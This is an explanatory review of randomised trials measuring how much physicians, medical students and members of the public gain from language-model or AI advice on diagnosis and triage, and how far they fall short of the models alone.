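A trial in Pakistan gives the firmest evidence of an assistance gap among physicians with open access to a chatbot. It ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and closely followed the diagnosis trial's design, with up to six vignettes in 75 minutes and a similar rubric. The model was GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, according to LUMS, the Pakistani university whose researchers led the trial. All the physicians had first completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes.

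*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a mean score of 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted uplift of 27.5 points, which is far more than in either American trial. Training may be part of the reason, but both groups had it, so the trial can't separate its effect from the model's. The control group also scored much lower than its American counterpart, which left more room for improvement.

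Unlike the American diagnosis trial, this one directly compared the model alone with physicians using it. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher (interval 5.5 to 17.5), even though the trained physicians gained a great deal from using it. LUMS reports that physicians outscored the model in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and context that the model had missed. Some of that 31% is probably ordinary variation in scores, but his explanation fits the idea that physicians know things the model overlooks.

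The table compares the four trials. The differences are simple subtractions, so they don't always match the adjusted figures above. The last column shows how much of the model's lead over the control group physicians gained by using the model.

| Trial | Control | Assisted | Model-alone | Uplift | Assistance gap | Share of lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, US, GPT-4 (medians) | 74 | 76 | 92 | 2 | 16 | 11% |
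| Diagnosis, published cases, Google model | 44.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 50% |
| Management, US, GPT-4 (means) | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 | 7.3 | 0.7 | 91% |
| Diagnosis, Pakistan, GPT-4o (means) | 42.6 | 71.4 | about 83 | 28.8 | 11.5 | 71% |

Physicians with the model did not outscore the model alone in any of these trials. A 2026 meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also found no general advantage for clinicians with AI over AI alone. But the trials differed widely in how much the model helped, with physicians closing between about a tenth and nine-tenths of the gap between their unassisted score and the model's. Even within this one profession, no one could have predicted the assisted score with any accuracy from the control and model-alone scores.

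The models in these trials all date from 2023 or 2024. Nobody appears to have published a trial that gives clinicians open access to a 2025 or 2026 model and also scores that model alone. Researchers have mostly stopped including a group of physicians who use the model. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists four comparisons of physicians and models published in 2026, and none reports a score for physicians using the model. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates written second opinions from much newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but treats the effect on clinicians as outside its scope. It also mentions a 2026 trial in which a redesigned workflow raised physicians' diagnostic scores, again without a clear advantage over the AI alone.

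The missing group, physicians using the newer model, matters because the models have improved so much. In one of the four comparisons, Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, on management vignettes. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, o1 scored a median of 89%, against 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for those with conventional resources. The two physician scores match the medians in Goh and colleagues' management trial. The difference between 89% and 41% is not an assistance gap, because the physicians used an older model. If physicians using o1 had gained nine-tenths of its lead over those with conventional resources, as they did with GPT-4, they would have scored about 84%. If they had gained only a tenth, as in the diagnosis trial, they would have scored below 40%.

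Based on results like these, some physicians now worry that having a physician supervise the model may sometimes make its answers less accurate, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a *JAMA* article. The Pakistani trial supports this for written cases. The same may not be true for patients, because a model working alone would first have to get the facts that a vignette supplies.

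Trials with real patients can't easily compare a model alone with a clinician using one, because the model would have to treat some patients alone. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes the nearest thing to a test in ordinary practice, a 2025 trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients. Clinicians used medical records software with or without a built-in language model, rather than an open chatbot. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the model, but the interval, from 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Because so few treatments failed in either group, the trial had little room to show a benefit even if the model was useful.

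## Trials that changed how physician and model work together

The 16-point assistance gap in the 2024 diagnosis trial could come from physicians' fixed habits, such as sticking to a first impression, or from how the researchers set up the exchange between physician and model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused that trial's vignettes and 19-point scoring but replaced the plain chatbot with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the clinician's.

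### Two opinions and a comparison

The researchers customised GPT-4 with a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user types anything, rather than retraining it. The prompt instructed the model to analyse the case independently, then list where its analysis and the clinician's agreed and differed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. Clinicians could then ask questions or argue with the model before submitting a final answer.

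The 70 participants were licensed US physicians, 39 residents and 31 fully trained, and nearly all worked in internal medicine. The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five people to one of two workflows. The first-opinion group (27 clinicians, 108 cases) pasted in the vignette and saw the model's analysis before answering. The second-opinion group (43 clinicians, 146 cases) first wrote a full answer using their usual resources, then pasted it in with the vignette and could revise it after reading the model's response.

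Scores averaged 85% when the model gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second, against 75% with usual resources alone. The gains were 9.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6), respectively. The difference between the two workflows could be due to chance. Much of the benefit came from fewer very poor answers.

The paper reports GPT-4's score alone as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. These figures are consistent if 87% is the mean and 90% is the median, rounded up. The clinicians' scores are means, so 87% is the fairer comparison. It gives an assistance gap of about 2 points for the first-opinion group and 5 for the second-opinion group. Using 90% would make the gaps 5 and 8 points.

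All three figures describe the same 30 answers, five per vignette, which the researchers picked at random from the model's opening analyses in the first-opinion group. Clinicians in that group received these answers, so poor questions can explain almost none of the group's remaining gap. The model-alone score may be slightly too low because the model suggested seven next steps without ranking them, and the graders counted only the first three.

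### What the trial can and cannot establish

Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the model alone and clinicians using it, but with only 30 model answers on six cases, the trial could easily have missed a 5-point gap. They chose the sample size to detect a 10-point difference between the two workflows, and they report no confidence interval for the comparison with the model alone.

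The trial also had no separate control group, so the 75% comes from the second-opinion group's own first answers. Comparing clinicians with themselves removes differences between people, but some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time. Clinicians who knew they could revise may also have put less effort into their first answers.

Neither problem seems large. The 2024 control group had no second chance and scored a median of 74%, so the first answers in the new trial seem to reflect normal effort. The first-opinion group answered only once and still scored 10 points higher than those first answers.

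It is less clear which part of the redesign helped. GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials, so Everett and colleagues credit the gains to the custom design. But nobody in their trial used ordinary ChatGPT, and the participants differed from those in 2024. The researchers report that 32% of the earlier participants were first-time users of generative AI, compared with 8% of the new ones. A facilitator also showed everyone how to paste in the whole case, though judging by the 2024 chat logs, this alone makes little difference.

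Conversation with the model doesn't seem to have been essential. A third of the second-opinion group typed nothing beyond the required input, and all of them still changed an answer after reading the model's analysis.

### Anchoring in both directions

In the second-opinion group, GPT-4 seems to have anchored on the clinician's answer. The system prompt told it to finish its own analysis before considering that answer, but the vignette and the answer arrived in the same message. Everett and colleagues noticed that the model's supposedly independent list of diagnoses often matched the clinician's.

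To check, the researchers sampled 29 cases from each group, covering two of the vignettes. In the second-opinion group, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the researchers compared clinicians' diagnoses with lists from the first-opinion group, which the model had produced without seeing anyone's answer, all three appeared in 3%. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of cases in the second-opinion group and 24% in the comparison with first-opinion lists.

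The sample is small and the researchers planned the analysis only after the trial, but 14 cases against 1 is unlikely to be chance. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little, and the clinician may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. The model listed five diagnoses, so a list that included all three of the clinician's had room for only two new ones. Nobody scored the model's analyses in the second-opinion group, so it is unclear how much worse they were. An obvious remedy is for the software to submit the vignette alone and add the clinician's answer only after the model has replied.

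Clinicians can anchor on the model too. Everett and colleagues suspect that this happened in the first-opinion group, but they could not measure it because those clinicians never gave an unaided answer. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which they call clinically actionable decisions, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher than the second-opinion group (1.1 to 16). Anchoring could produce this result, because clinicians who are pulled towards a model that is usually right will score higher on average, but it would also make the model's errors harder to catch. Chanda and colleagues found a similar effect with citations, which made physicians more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

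In the second-opinion group, clinicians' answers improved on average after the model's input, but some got worse. Scores on the actionable decisions, worth 4 points per case, rose in 52 of 146 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%), where the clinician would have done better to ignore the model. Eight cases went from no points to full marks, while 11 of the 12 falls were of a single point. In total, clinicians gained 102 points and lost 13.

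### Training people to use the advice

The Pakistani trial with GPT-4o could not test whether training helps, because everyone in it had the training. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025) registered a trial with the same limitation, since all doctors in it complete at least ten hours of training.

*Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied training, though with medical students and an image-reading system instead of physicians and a language model. The researchers gave 336 second-year students at a Chinese hospital a lecture on lung disease, then a 25-minute recorded workshop on ten real cases. Half of the students saw a version in which the lecturer explained the system's markings on each scan, including its estimate of the chance of cancer. All the students then judged whether 30 chest scans showed cancer, half with the system's markings and half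 without. The correct answers came from tissue samples or three years of follow-up.

Students got about 68% right with neither the special training nor the system's help during the test, 71% with only the training, 75% with only the system's help, and 81% with both. He et al. give the system's own accuracy as 85%, which is not a whole number of scans out of 30. Their figures for how often students departed from its advice imply that it was right on 25, or 83%. If so, the special training cut the assistance gap from about 8 points to 2.

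The special training made students more willing to accept right advice but no better at spotting wrong advice. Among students who had the system during the test, those with standard training rejected 23% of its right answers, while those with special training rejected 16%. Both groups rejected about two-thirds of its wrong answers. The specially trained students lost about 13 points by rejecting right answers and gained 11 by catching wrong ones.

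Students who had the system but only standard training had higher average accuracy than students with no help, because they raised far fewer false alarms. But they also caught fewer cancers, 71% against 79%, a risk to patients that average accuracy doesn't show. Students with both the system and the special training caught 83%.

Physicians can be misled by a model's errors even after long training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six vignettes and could choose to consult GPT-4o. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and planted clinically significant errors in the other group's. About 70% of physicians consulted the model, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower, according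 to NEJM Clinician. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial did not test whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

### Rules about responsibility

Physicians may also treat advice differently depending on who will be held responsible for a mistake. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, asked 96 physicians to diagnose ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam. The physicians gave a first diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning, and could then revise their diagnosis if it differed from the model's.

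The four groups of 24 differed only in what the researchers told them about responsibility. One group read that physicians were fully responsible, and another read that responsibility was shared equally. Under a "dynamic" rule, the third group received reminders of their accountability when they disagreed with the model. The comparison group had no special rule.

| Rule | Final accuracy | Difference from no rule (95% interval) |
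|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 71.7% | +12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| No special rule | 59.2% | |

The comparison group also used GPT-5.2, so these differences are changes in the assisted score, not uplift. If the result holds up, a few lines of text can change that score as much as access to a model did in some other trials.

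There are reasons for caution, however. Physicians under the dynamic and equal rules changed their answers about equally often, and more often than the comparison group, yet accuracy rose under one rule and seemed to fall under the other. That could happen if physicians followed the model in different cases under each rule, but it is surprising if the model was nearly always right. Liu and Wu report no model-alone score, but GPT-4 already came close to expert performance on the US licensing exam, so GPT-5.2 alone may well have scored above 72% on these cases. If so, even the best rule left a sizeable assistance gap.

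### Specialised and newer models

Another option is to change the model. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained a fairly small open model, RaDaR, on about 154,000 real and synthetic cases of rare disease. They randomly assigned physicians to use internet search alone or internet search plus RaDaR. The 76 who finished each had five cases from a Beijing hospital. Unaided, both groups got about one case in eight right. Accuracy rose to 28.0% with search alone and 49.4% with search plus RaDaR, a difference of 21.4 percentage points (11.2 to 31.7).

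Chen and colleagues did not report a score for RaDaR alone on the trial's cases. On a larger set of records from the same hospital, RaDaR's list of five diagnoses included the right one 66.9% of the time. This suggests an assistance gap, but the cases and scoring rules differed too much to estimate its size. No group in the trial used a general-purpose model, so the trial can't show that specialisation helped.

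Physicians with RaDaR were also more confident when they were wrong. They reported high or very high confidence in 66% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27% for physicians with search alone.

One trial gave physicians open access to a 2026 model and also scored models alone on the same cases. It appears in an updated version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The researchers based 100 cases on real requests for advice from primary care doctors to specialists, and had experts rate the possible actions in each. A plan scored well if it included the appropriate actions and avoided inappropriate ones, with more weight on those that could cause serious harm.

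Each of 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked, including AI. They did better in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, but physicians who used AI still scored below leading models alone. Physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Conversations averaged only 1.8 exchanges, and longer ones were no better than short ones.

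Some of these omissions may reflect brief writing more than poor judgment. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Wu and colleagues gave physicians and models the same instruction to be thorough, but writing a thorough plan takes a physician far more effort.

### How close clinicians have come to the model

The trials by Everett and colleagues and by He and colleagues make it possible to calculate the assistance gap directly. The table uses 83% for the image-reading system.

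| Arrangement | Control | Assisted | Model-alone | Assistance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, GPT-4 gives first opinion | 75 | 85 | 87 | 2 |
| Physicians, GPT-4 gives second opinion | 75 | 82 | 87 | 5 |
| Students, image-reading system, standard training | 68 | 75 | 83 | 8 |
| Students, image-reading system, special training | 71 | 81 | 83 | 2 |

None of these arrangements led people to outscore the model alone, and neither did open access to GPT-5.4. But the gap shrank from 16 points to between 2 and 5 on the same vignettes, with a similar score for GPT-4 alone, so it is clearly not a fixed property of physicians.

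The specially trained students would have scored about 88%, beating the system's 83%, if they had rejected half as many right answers while catching just as many wrong ones.

Wu and colleagues found similar unused potential among physicians. They calculated that if physicians had added every GPT-5.4 suggestion to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' plans and the answers they got from GPT-5.4. No physician worked this way, and the calculation doesn't show whether the combined plans would beat the best score a model could reach alone. Adding every suggestion also takes no clinical judgment, so software could do it once the physician had written a plan.

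## A trial with members of the public

Patients also consult chatbots, and most lack a doctor's sense of which symptoms matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much chatbots help such people in a trial with 1,298 participants in the UK. The Oxford-led team worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. Participants imagined facing a scenario at home, then said what condition might explain it and where they should seek help. The researchers randomly assigned them to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever sources they would normally consult. Most of the control group used a search engine.

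Given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, while participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP, in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for participants using them. The assistance gap was at least 60 points for conditions and at least 12 for the course of action.

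Chatbot users did no better than the control group on either measure, and the chatbots seem to have made them worse at identifying conditions. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, people who used search engines identified the problem more than 40% of the time, and Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, called their lead over chatbot users statistically meaningful. Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. That conclusion is fair for identifying conditions, but the two groups did about equally well at deciding where to seek help, which arguably matters more for a patient's safety. Both groups tended to underestimate how serious the scenarios were, as Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) note in *AI in primary care*.

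### Where the right answers got lost

The press release *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems. Users often didn't know which facts to give, slight changes in their questions produced very different answers, and the answers mixed good and bad suggestions. Missing facts and unlucky wording are failures of elicitation, because they stop the model from giving its best answer. Mixed suggestions mainly make the answer harder to judge.

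One participant told a model about "severe stomach pains" that had lasted an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. The participant had left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, which would probably have pointed to gallstones. Users seemed to be at fault in about half of the failures, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted New York Times article.

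In an invented example, a man writes that his lower back has ached since he moved a sofa, and asks what he can do about it. The model recommends painkillers and gentle movement, and advises him to see his GP if the pain hasn't eased in a few weeks. This is sensible advice for a strained back. But since this morning he has also had trouble passing urine, which he didn't mention because he thought it was a separate problem. Together, the two symptoms can mean that something is pressing on the nerves at the base of his spine, and he needs to go to hospital immediately. The model would very likely have told him so if he had mentioned the second symptom, or if it had asked whether he had noticed anything else.

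In the trial's best-known example, two participants described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o in different words. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and received advice to seek immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache" and received a reply suggesting a possible migraine and rest in a dark room.

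The word "suddenly" is medically important. Doctors ask how fast a headache came on because a bleed typically causes severe pain within seconds or minutes. The second user left out a symptom without knowing it. GPT-4o was also partly at fault, since a severe headache with a stiff neck is a warning sign even without a sudden onset, and it could have asked how quickly the pain began.

Even users who eventually mention everything may get worse answers than the researchers did. Mahdi told Science News that people tend to give information gradually rather than all at once. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that models perform much worse when the same information is spread over several messages.

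Elicitation explains only part of the gap. Payne and colleagues report that the models often suggested a relevant condition during the conversation, but participants frequently left it out of their final answer. If, for illustration, a relevant condition came up in 60% of conversations, elicitation would account for about 35 points of the 60-point gap, and the other 25 would come from users who were shown a relevant condition but didn't submit it. Some may have rejected it, while others may have overlooked it among the other suggestions.

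The models also made mistakes, such as giving one participant an emergency number with too few digits. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that the researchers inspected 30 cases by hand and found misleading or incorrect information from the models and incomplete or incorrect information from users.

### Why the gap is wider than among physicians

In the 2024 diagnosis trial, physicians using GPT-4 scored 16 points below the model alone. In both trials, the researchers gave the model the whole case when they tested it alone, while users had to decide what to tell it. Physicians are better than laypeople at deciding what to include, and the chat logs from the physicians' trials showed no clear benefit from pasting in the full text.

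Laypeople also have less medical knowledge than physicians. When a model gives no uplift, the assistance gap equals the model's lead over the control group. That lead was 18 points in the physicians' trial and about 55 points in identifying conditions in the Oxford trial. Even if the chatbots had helped neither group, the gap would have been about three times as wide for the public. Poor elicitation helps explain why participants in the Oxford trial gained nothing from the models, but the gap was so wide because they started from a lower baseline.

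The two gaps are measured on different scales, because physicians earned most of their points for written reasoning, while the Oxford participants had to name a condition. A model that lists several conditions also has more chances to include a relevant one than a person who writes a single guess.

Even with the full scenario, the models struggled to tell urgent cases from less urgent ones, so they had less of an advantage to pass on to people choosing a course of action. The smaller gap on this measure therefore doesn't mean that people made better use of the advice. The models' difficulty fits earlier research: *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that language models alone chose the right level of care in 58% to 76% of cases and laypeople in 47% to 62%.

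### When researchers enter the symptoms

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a German trial in which 600 laypeople each received one of 27 descriptions that patients had written of their own symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and could change their answer. The researchers had already entered the symptoms, so participants only had to read the advice.

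ChatGPT still did not improve participants' accuracy. They chose correctly 54.8% of the time before seeing its advice and 54.2% afterwards. With Ada, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. Ada alone had solved 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%, which implies an assistance gap of about 6 points.

ChatGPT's advice seems to have made people more cautious. Of the 299 participants who saw it, 39 moved to a more urgent option and 11 to a less urgent one. Their accuracy on emergencies rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, although there were too few emergencies to rule out chance. On cases that needed only self-care, accuracy fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. In a separate interview, one person who had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent said that ChatGPT's answer, which listed the worst possibilities first, had confused them.

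So a complete description of the symptoms is not enough when the model's advice on urgency is poor or hard to use. The trial provides little evidence about naming conditions, which the Oxford models rarely failed to do once they had the full case. It also can't show how many people ignored good advice, because the published counts of how often participants changed their answers are inconsistent. For the Ada group, the paper lists 170 cases in which a participant was wrong at first and the app was right, but only about 141 people in the group were wrong at first.

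### Simulated patients

To avoid the cost of recruiting people, some researchers have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios. The chatbots again performed well, and neither these simulations nor multiple-choice benchmarks predicted the failures with real users.

Research outside medicine suggests why. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks from *τ-bench*, which tests how AI agents handle customer-service requests. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike in style, with little of the frustration or ambiguity of real users. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. A simulated patient with the same faults would probably report the sudden onset of a headache clearly and early.

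Simulations can also mislead developers about what needs fixing. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), real users were responsible for 62.2% of failed tasks. When the users were simulated, the agents were responsible for 48.9% of failures, a much larger share than with real people. A developer who saw only the simulated conversations might spend too much time correcting the agent's errors and too little on helping users explain what they need.

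One remedy is to make simulated patients worse at communicating. *VeriSim* (2026) did this and found that the accuracy of three medical models fell by 16 to 22 percentage points. Human raters gave the conversations an average of 4.05 out of 5 for realism, but a conversation can look realistic without reproducing the mistakes patients make. Researchers who score only the model's diagnosis also miss cases in which a patient sees the right answer but writes down a different one.

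Simulated patients may still be a cheap way to find some of a model's weaknesses. But they are a poor replacement for human participants until researchers have checked them against real people on the same kind of task. The same is true of simulated novices in misuse tests. In the Oxford trial, an evaluator who relied on simulations would have concluded that the chatbots worked well for the public.

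### Newer models and people's own symptoms

The Oxford trial used models that were current in late 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had since retired the version in the study and that its newer models were significantly better at answering health questions. But better medical knowledge alone can't close much of the gap in identifying conditions, because the older models already got 94.9% right when given the full scenario. Newer models would have to help mainly by getting the relevant facts from users and stating their conclusions more clearly.

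Chatbots may be getting better at asking follow-up questions. According to OpenAI, current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask one than the earlier version. Andrew Bean, the study's lead author, thinks chatbots should do some of the work of finding out which symptoms matter. But a model can ask more questions without asking the right ones, and OpenAI's figure doesn't show that users make better decisions.

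Sayres and colleagues at Google tested a chatbot designed to ask for missing details. In a blinded study, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both this chatbot and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. They rated the chatbot that asked for details as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. But the study measured what people thought of the conversations, and laypeople's ratings can be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about equally well, while five physicians saw clear differences in quality.

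In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a member of the Oxford team argues that studies of newer models in triage suggest the same problems remain. The article doesn't name those studies, so it is weak evidence that newer models have the same assistance gap.

Ethan Goh, who led the American physician trials, raised a different objection, that people may use a chatbot differently when asking about their own health instead of a made-up case. They can answer questions about symptoms that no scenario mentions, and they have more reason to keep asking. But a real patient first has to notice the facts that a written scenario supplies, so it is unclear whether the trial overstates or understates the difficulty. Some encouraging evidence comes from patients using a symptom-assessment platform, which Cotte and colleagues found reduced uncertainty and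 led to more appropriate use of care, according to Cheng (2026) in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*. However, the German trial showed that such a tool can help where an ordinary chatbot does not.

A larger Chinese trial, completed in July 2025, could better test how laypeople use advice. According to the trial record (Syfrah, 2025), the researchers planned to recruit 6,360 people and give each one of 48 written cases. Participants answered once without help, then used either DeepSeek's language models or a search engine and answered again. The researchers also tested four models alone and 33 physicians on the same cases. The record contains no results, but this design could provide scores for models alone, people alone, and people using a model. It could also show how often people abandoned a correct first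 answer after using the model.

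## Studies of which model answers users trust

In the Oxford trial with the public, people lost points both by asking poor questions and by not using correct answers, and the published figures don't show how many points they lost to each. Researchers can isolate the second problem by having people answer a question before and after seeing a prepared answer from the model. Participants in this design don't write prompts, so any gap between their final answers and the model's comes from which answers they believed and acted on.

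### Counting what physicians gained and lost

In their August 2026 dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues published enough counts to show exactly where physicians fell short of the model. The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in all. After first answering each question, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook and passes the most relevant extracts to Meta's Llama-4 Scout. The model then picks an option and cites the extracts it used. The physicians had to mark whether each extract supported the model's answer before they kept or changed their own.

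Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. Relative AI reliance (RAIR), which measures switching to right advice, was 64.3% (95% confidence interval 56.9 to 71.4). Relative self-reliance (RSR), which measures resisting wrong advice, was 64.6% (51.0 to 78.4).

Chanda and colleagues say that the assisted physicians did not beat CORA. They don't say how far short the physicians fell, but readers can easily calculate the gap from the counts in the paper.

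| First answer / model's answer | Decisions | Right at the end | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / right | 473 | 467 | −6 |
| Wrong / right | 171 | 110 | −61 |
| Right / wrong | 48 | 31 | +31 |
| Wrong / wrong | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **All decisions** | **736** | **608** | **−36** |

The model was right in 644 decisions (87.5%) and the physicians in 608 (82.6%), an assistance gap of 36 decisions, or 4.9 points. Physicians failed to adopt 61 of the model's right answers and dropped 6 right answers that they had shared with it. They also kept 31 right answers of their own when the model was wrong, which reduced the net loss from 67 decisions to 36.

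Two other figures in the paper support the 87.5%. CORA correctly answered 86.4% of the questions in the pool from which the researchers drew their sample. Its accuracy on the 192 questions that three physicians each rated also works out at 87.5%.

The physicians were about equally good at accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice. But they had 171 chances to lose a point by rejecting a right answer and 48 to gain one by catching a wrong answer. They would have needed a rate of about 81% on both to match the model, because they also had to make up for the 6 shared answers they dropped. Perfect judgment would have given them 94%. The gap doesn't depend much on the imprecise RSR figure. Even if both true rates were at the top of their confidence intervals, the physicians would have scored about 2.4 points below the model.

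The 11.8-point improvement is harder to interpret. The study had no separate control group, so some of the gain may come from a second look at the question, and nobody tested how the guidelines alone would have affected these physicians' answers. The study also differs from everyday use in ways that probably affect trust. Answering first may have lowered RAIR, and the physicians had to read and rate every citation, which many users would skip if they could.

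### When a citation seems to support the answer

Physicians trusted the model's answer more when they thought the citations supported it. The next table covers decisions in which only the physician or only the model was right, grouped by whether the physician thought at least one extract supported the model's answer.

| | Some citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
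| Adopted the model's right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own right answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians adopted correct advice more than twice as often when it appeared to have support, but their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 34.8%. They gave up their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong answer appeared to have support.

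A citation can be on the right topic without proving the answer. Suppose the question is how much of a cream to prescribe for a child, and the model gives the adult dose. The extract it cites covers the right disease and cream, but its dosing advice is for adults. A hurried reader sees that the disease and cream match and marks the answer as supported. Chanda and colleagues think physicians did not reliably distinguish extracts that proved an answer from those that only shared its topic.

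The cells for wrong advice contain only 23 and 25 decisions. Their confidence intervals (17.2 to 52.6 and 79.2 to 100) don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 57 points. Several physicians answered the same questions, so a few misleading questions may account for many of the 23 decisions.

The researchers also did not assign support at random. The physicians rated the extracts after seeing the model's answer, and those who already doubted their own answers may have been more likely both to see support and to switch answers. Adding a supportive-looking citation to a wrong answer might therefore have a smaller effect than the table suggests. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with extracts that support them, contradict them, or only match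 the topic, or with no extract.

The counts suggest that physicians would barely have done better by trusting the model only when a citation seemed to support its answer. In the 219 decisions where only the physician or only the model was right, this rule would have given 146 right answers. The physicians actually got 141, and always switching to the model's answer would have given 171. When the physicians saw no support, the model was more likely to be wrong, but it was still right more often than they were, in 50 of the 75 disagreements. They rejected 33 of those 50 right answers.

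### Beliefs about where a model is reliable

People also judge an answer by what they already think the model is good at, an opinion they usually form from a handful of earlier exchanges. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form this opinion. They asked participants to estimate the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 examples this way, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

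For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their mind. When people did generalise, a small language model, BERT, could learn to predict how they would do so fairly well. The model predicted that people would change their minds more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

These generalisations work well for other people but badly for models. Someone who can calculate a country's marginal propensity to consume can surely do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B answered such an economics question correctly and then failed at arithmetic. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), later work by Dreyfuss and Raux found that people project human ideas of difficulty onto language models, where they don't apply.

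Vafa and colleagues give an example in which a better model leads to worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The first model's user sees its limits and asks it only arithmetic questions, so every answer is right. The second model's user concludes that it can do all mathematics. If this user divides their questions equally among the three subjects, a third of the answers are wrong.

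To test whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored the match between people's predicted beliefs and the performance of eight models. If *b* is a person's belief that the model will get a question right, and *y* is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, the score before scaling is

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

The first part of the score rewards confidence in answers that turn out right, and the second rewards doubt about answers that turn out wrong. A larger α gives more weight to doubt, which suits someone who stands to lose a lot from a wrong answer. With α at 1, which represents someone who uses the model whenever they think it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569. For someone who uses the model only when 99% sure it is right, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a far weaker model. People had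 seen GPT-4 do well and would have trusted it too widely.

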